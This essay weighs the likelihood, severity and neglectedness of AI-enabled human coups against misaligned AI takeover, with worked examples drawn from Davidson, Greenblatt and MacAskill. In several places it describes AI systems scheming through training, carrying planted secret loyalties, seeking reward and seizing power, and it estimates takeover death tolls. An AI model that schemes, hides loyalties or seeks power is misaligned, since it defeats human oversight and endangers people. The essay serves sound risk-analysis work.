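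Keeping a model internal reduces the number of people who might misuse it or run it carelessly. It does less to reduce the risk from a misaligned model that is already doing AI research inside the company, with access to the systems that train its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping a model internal is also close to the worst arrangement for coup risk in Davidson and colleagues' analysis, because a few executives would have abilities that nobody outside the company could match or even examine.

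Suppose that, in the worked example, keeping models internal raised the chance of alignment from 80% to 82% and the chance of a coup if AI is obedient from 12.5% to 17%. Takeover risk would fall from 10% to 9%, while coup risk would rise from 10% to about 14%. A company could avoid much of the increase in coup risk by letting auditors, a government safety institute and legislators from different parties use the models under supervision. Stopping the training of new models would lower both risks, at least until another developer caught up.

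### What the government has asked for

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The underlying accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

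If the companies keep these commitments, both an AI takeover and a coup by a company should become somewhat less likely. How much less depends on whether the auditors look for planted loyalties as well as accidental ones, and whether they can examine what the chief executive asks the AI to do. The commitments do little to prevent an executive coup, because companies made them to an administration and they don't limit what a president may ask of military AI.

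Limits that developers put in their government contracts could do more, and Davidson and colleagues consider contracts one of the most practical safeguards. But these limits may be hard to defend. In 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws in a dispute over military use of AI, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. A government that can punish a supplier, or switch to a more compliant one, has strong leverage in negotiating what its AI will refuse to do. So although having several developers makes a secret loyalty harder to plant, it may make it easier for a president to get AI that obeys him. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would remove this disadvantage.

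Fear of a coup by a company could also give a president a reason to put his own allies in charge of AI. That could weaken safeguards such as a rule that three people must approve any dangerous use. If each of the three had a 20% chance of going along with a plot, and they decided independently, all three would agree less than 1% of the time. If the president chose three allies who each had an 80% chance of going along, all three would agree about half the time. The rule would offer much protection against an executive coup only if some of the approvals had to come from people the president can't appoint or dismiss, such as judges and legislators from the opposing party.

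## Why equal likelihood would not mean equal priority

Many people who compare the odds of a coup and an AI takeover want to know which one to work on. Davidson told AXRP that AI takeover matters more but that extra work on coups would do more good. The value of an extra person's work on a risk is roughly

*p* × *s* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of the outcome, *s* is the share of the future's value it would destroy, and *r* is the fraction of the risk that the extra person would remove. If the two outcomes are equally likely, only *s* and *r* matter to the comparison. Suppose a coup would destroy a tenth as much value as an AI takeover. If so few people worked on coups that one more could remove thirty times as large a fraction of the risk, that person would do three times as much good there.

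### People and AIs that would seize power

Davidson compared the severity of the two outcomes in his Forethought essay on human takeover, first posted in January 2025. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still gain from both when nobody is watching. Developers can watch an AI much more closely during training and reward kindness and honesty more consistently. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

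But a randomly chosen person probably wouldn't take over the world. Davidson thinks the fair comparison is between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power. This makes him more worried about AI, because its values could vary much more than people's do. For example, suppose we scored how good each human's and each AI's values are, and the scores followed bell curves. Suppose also that humans averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −1 would seize power. The humans who seized power would then average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, even though the typical AI has better values than the typical human.

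Davidson doubts that such a cut-off is realistic, because he thinks whether somebody seizes power depends more on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are.

Davidson also expects the humans who seized power to be unusually self-obsessed, and some might be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. He thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, such as when exchanging threats with other powers, though a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them. On balance, he leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

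Davidson based his optimism on chatbots that developers trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. His most serious counterargument is that future systems will probably learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming and AI research, which reward them for finishing on time and using resources well. An AI with those drives might use the future for things that have almost no value to people. Reward-seeking increased in OpenAI's o3 during training, which makes this more worrying than it was when Davidson wrote the essay.

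Some commenters on Forethought's essay argued that how bad an AI takeover would be depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, even an AI that takes over may have fairly good values. If it is hard, an AI capable of taking over could have been scheming throughout its training, so the good behavior of today's chatbots offers little reassurance. This seems right, and it means a forecaster who expects AI takeover because alignment is very hard should also expect the takeover to be worse.

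Others argued that AI takeover is more likely than a coup to end in human extinction. Once people have food and shelter, most of what they want, including love, admiration and even fear, comes from other people, so a dictator would have reasons to keep some people alive. One commenter answered that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people. A Hitler who could replace anyone with AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. But the survivors' descendants might eventually get a better government, which extinction would make impossible.

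The better chance of recovering from a coup is a strong reason to think it would be less bad than a misaligned AI takeover. Human rulers die, and people around them can sometimes persuade them to change course. Davidson replied that a ruler would ask superintelligent AI how to secure his power. Davidson's critic accepted that AI might make the ruler immortal, but still thought a human would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence. This advantage is larger if the coup affects only one country than if the ruler controls the world.

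Another argument for preferring human rule to AI rule is that dictators rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so life near the ruler might be terrible while most of the universe went well. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as physically possible might send machines to collect all the matter they could reach, leaving nothing for anyone else.

### Would a coup select for cruelty?

People who seized power in the past often had to manipulate allies, betray rivals and order killings, so the process favoured people who were good at these things and didn't mind doing them. Filan also suggested to Davidson that anyone who stages a coup is probably more warlike than most people.

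If AI does the political manoeuvring and machines do the fighting, an AI-enabled coup might select for technical foresight more than a taste for dominating people. This is a reasonable doubt about company leaders, but it is less convincing for presidents, who have to succeed in politics before they have the opportunity to attempt a coup.

A coup plotter who isn't cruel has still decided to overrule everyone else, and might become worse once nobody could object. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats human control of very advanced AI as a potential catastrophe alongside misalignment, partly because plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. One-person rule could also end the public debate through which societies have corrected moral mistakes, although AI propaganda might damage that debate in a democracy too.

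### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a misaligned takeover would on average kill about half of the people alive at the time, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Part of the danger comes from the fight for power, since killing many people might help an AI to win or stay in control. Another part comes afterwards. An AI with complete power and no wish to keep people alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a year and take less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to do so might be enough to save them.

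Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people. It might care about them a little, or expect somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient or because several AIs are racing to expand. Together these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and protects people from industrial growth. One reader put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

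If AI takeover has a 10% chance and would kill half of humanity, its expected death toll is 5% of humanity, or about 400 million people. A coup with the same probability would have to kill half of humanity to match it. Davidson noted on AXRP that coups often involve no bloodshed. A dictator with a robot army might kill far more people than past coup leaders did, or start a world war, but few coups in a single country would kill close to half of the world's people. On deaths alone, AI takeover is therefore clearly worse.

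### The very long run

Longtermists, who give great weight to people living far in the future, might still disagree about which outcome is worse. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that she once found extinction the obvious priority because it is permanent, while the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. She now gives somewhat more weight to other risks, partly because AI might let a dictator live indefinitely, but she isn't convinced that extreme power concentration and AI takeover are roughly comparable.

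MacAskill replied that extinction is the wrong way to think about AI takeover. He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. He also expects AI to spread to the stars in essentially all of these futures. On this view, a misaligned takeover and a human dictatorship both matter mainly because they would determine who guides that future, and the human survivors of an AI takeover might have no influence over it.

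A coup's long-run importance also depends on where it happens. Davidson told AXRP that from a "hard-nosed, longtermist" point of view, a coup in a weak country matters much less, because its dictator would probably never control much of space. From a humanitarian point of view, it would still be awful for the people there.

A coup in the United States might not lead to world rule. Suppose 30% of such coups did, and the rest did no permanent damage. If world rule were as bad as AI takeover, the average US coup would be 30% as bad as AI takeover. If world rule destroyed half as much value as AI takeover, the figure would be 15%.

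### When preventing a coup does harm

A neglected problem isn't worth working on if solving it makes the future worse. A critic raised this possibility by telling Davidson and colleagues that a human takeover might save humanity from AI takeover.

Suppose a coup destroys a share *s* of the future's value and AI takeover destroys nearly all of it. Suppose also that a successful coup would rule out AI takeover, but if people prevent the coup, AI takes over with probability *d*. Preventing the coup saves *s* but loses *d* on average, so it helps only if *s* is greater than *d*. The table shows the results of preventing 100 such coups when *s* is one tenth, counting the whole value of one future as 1.

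| Chance that AI takes over instead (*d*) | Value saved from coups | Value lost to AI takeover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | +5 |

If *s* is one tenth, preventing a coup is harmful when *d* is 20% and useful when *d* is 5%. Finnveden expects successful coups mostly to replace futures in which nobody takes over, which would make *d* low. Someone who agrees with Davidson's essay that a human takeover could be as bad as an AI takeover would put *s* close to 1 for a coup that would lead to world rule, and so needn't worry about *d* in that case.

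The calculation is also too favourable to coups, because it assumes that AI never takes over after one. If one successful coup in ten ended with AI in power, the average loss from a coup would be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1, or 19% of the future's value. Preventing 100 coups would then have a net effect of −1 if *d* is 20% and +14 if it is 5%. A fairly small chance that the ruler loses control to AI would therefore remove most of the case for letting coups happen.

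Davidson replied to the critic that it is better to judge specific measures than to discuss coup prevention in general, and that many measures reduce both risks. For example, suppose better alignment audits reduce the chance of a coup by two percentage points. With *s* at one tenth and *d* at 20%, preventing those coups would lower the future's expected value by 0.2%. But if the audits also catch enough misaligned AI to directly reduce the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point, that would raise the expected value by about 0.5%, for a net gain of 0.3%.

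Davidson's reply is persuasive for audits and for security against insiders. A measure that stops coups without making AI safer must still meet the condition that *s* is greater than *d*, and one that makes AI takeover more likely must meet a stricter condition.

### How much neglect matters

In May 2026, responding to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated that, after adjusting for quality, the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to extreme power concentration enabled by AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has funded much of the early work on both problems. MacAskill thought part of the recent interest in power concentration was correcting this imbalance.

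Extra work usually achieves less in a crowded field, because other people have already done the most useful things. A simple way to model this is to assume that the fraction of a risk an extra person removes is inversely proportional to the resources already devoted to it. The table uses this assumption to compare an extra person's work on coups with the same person's work on AI takeover, supposing that the two outcomes are equally likely and a coup is a tenth as bad. A value of 1 means the person would do equal good in either field.

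| Resources for AI takeover compared with coups | If preventing coups never leads to AI takeover | If it does 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 times | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 10 | 5 |

At the top of MacAskill's range, the greater neglect of coups easily makes up for a coup being a tenth as bad as AI takeover. It barely does at the bottom, where a 5% chance of AI takeover after each prevented coup is enough to make AI takeover the better problem to work on. Likelihood also matters, because every value in the table would fall to a quarter of its size if AI takeover were four times as likely as a coup.

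MacAskill's estimate probably exaggerates how neglected coups are. It leaves out judges, journalists, political scientists and civil servants who protect democracy but don't think of themselves as working on AI. Some spending on AI safety also reduces coup risk. But hardly any of these people are working out whom a robot army should obey, so specialised work on AI-enabled coups may be as neglected as he suggests.

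Priority also depends on whether more effort would help. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power. That favours acting early, because a leader who already has a clear opportunity would be much harder to persuade. Progress seems least likely in countries where the ruler is already strong. Davidson told AXRP that he wasn't enthusiastic about outside intervention there. The main thing he could suggest was that people who still have some power be encouraged to recognise the danger and try to outmanoeuvre the ruler.

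Hutchinson also says alignment work may be less valuable than it used to be, because AI has turned out to understand what people want better than many researchers expected, and more people now work on the remaining problems. She thinks the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers, which makes work on power concentration more valuable. But she worries that less rational influences, such as political division in the United States and the drama around OpenAI's board, have also affected longtermists' priorities.

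### A survey of sixteen people

MacAskill offered some evidence that priorities had shifted. At the Existential Security Summit in February 2026, he asked people to imagine placing a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas. Their combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned AI that seeks power
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after the arrival of human-level AI
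5. Biological risks
6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade, meaning cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other
9. The governance of space

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably unrepresentative. He also works at Forethought, which had been arguing for more attention to power concentration, so the result is weak evidence about what AI safety specialists in general believe.

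The survey was about priorities, not probabilities. A respondent who thought power concentration was half as likely as AI takeover could still have put it first because so few people were working on it. The category could also include gradual power concentration, not just coups.
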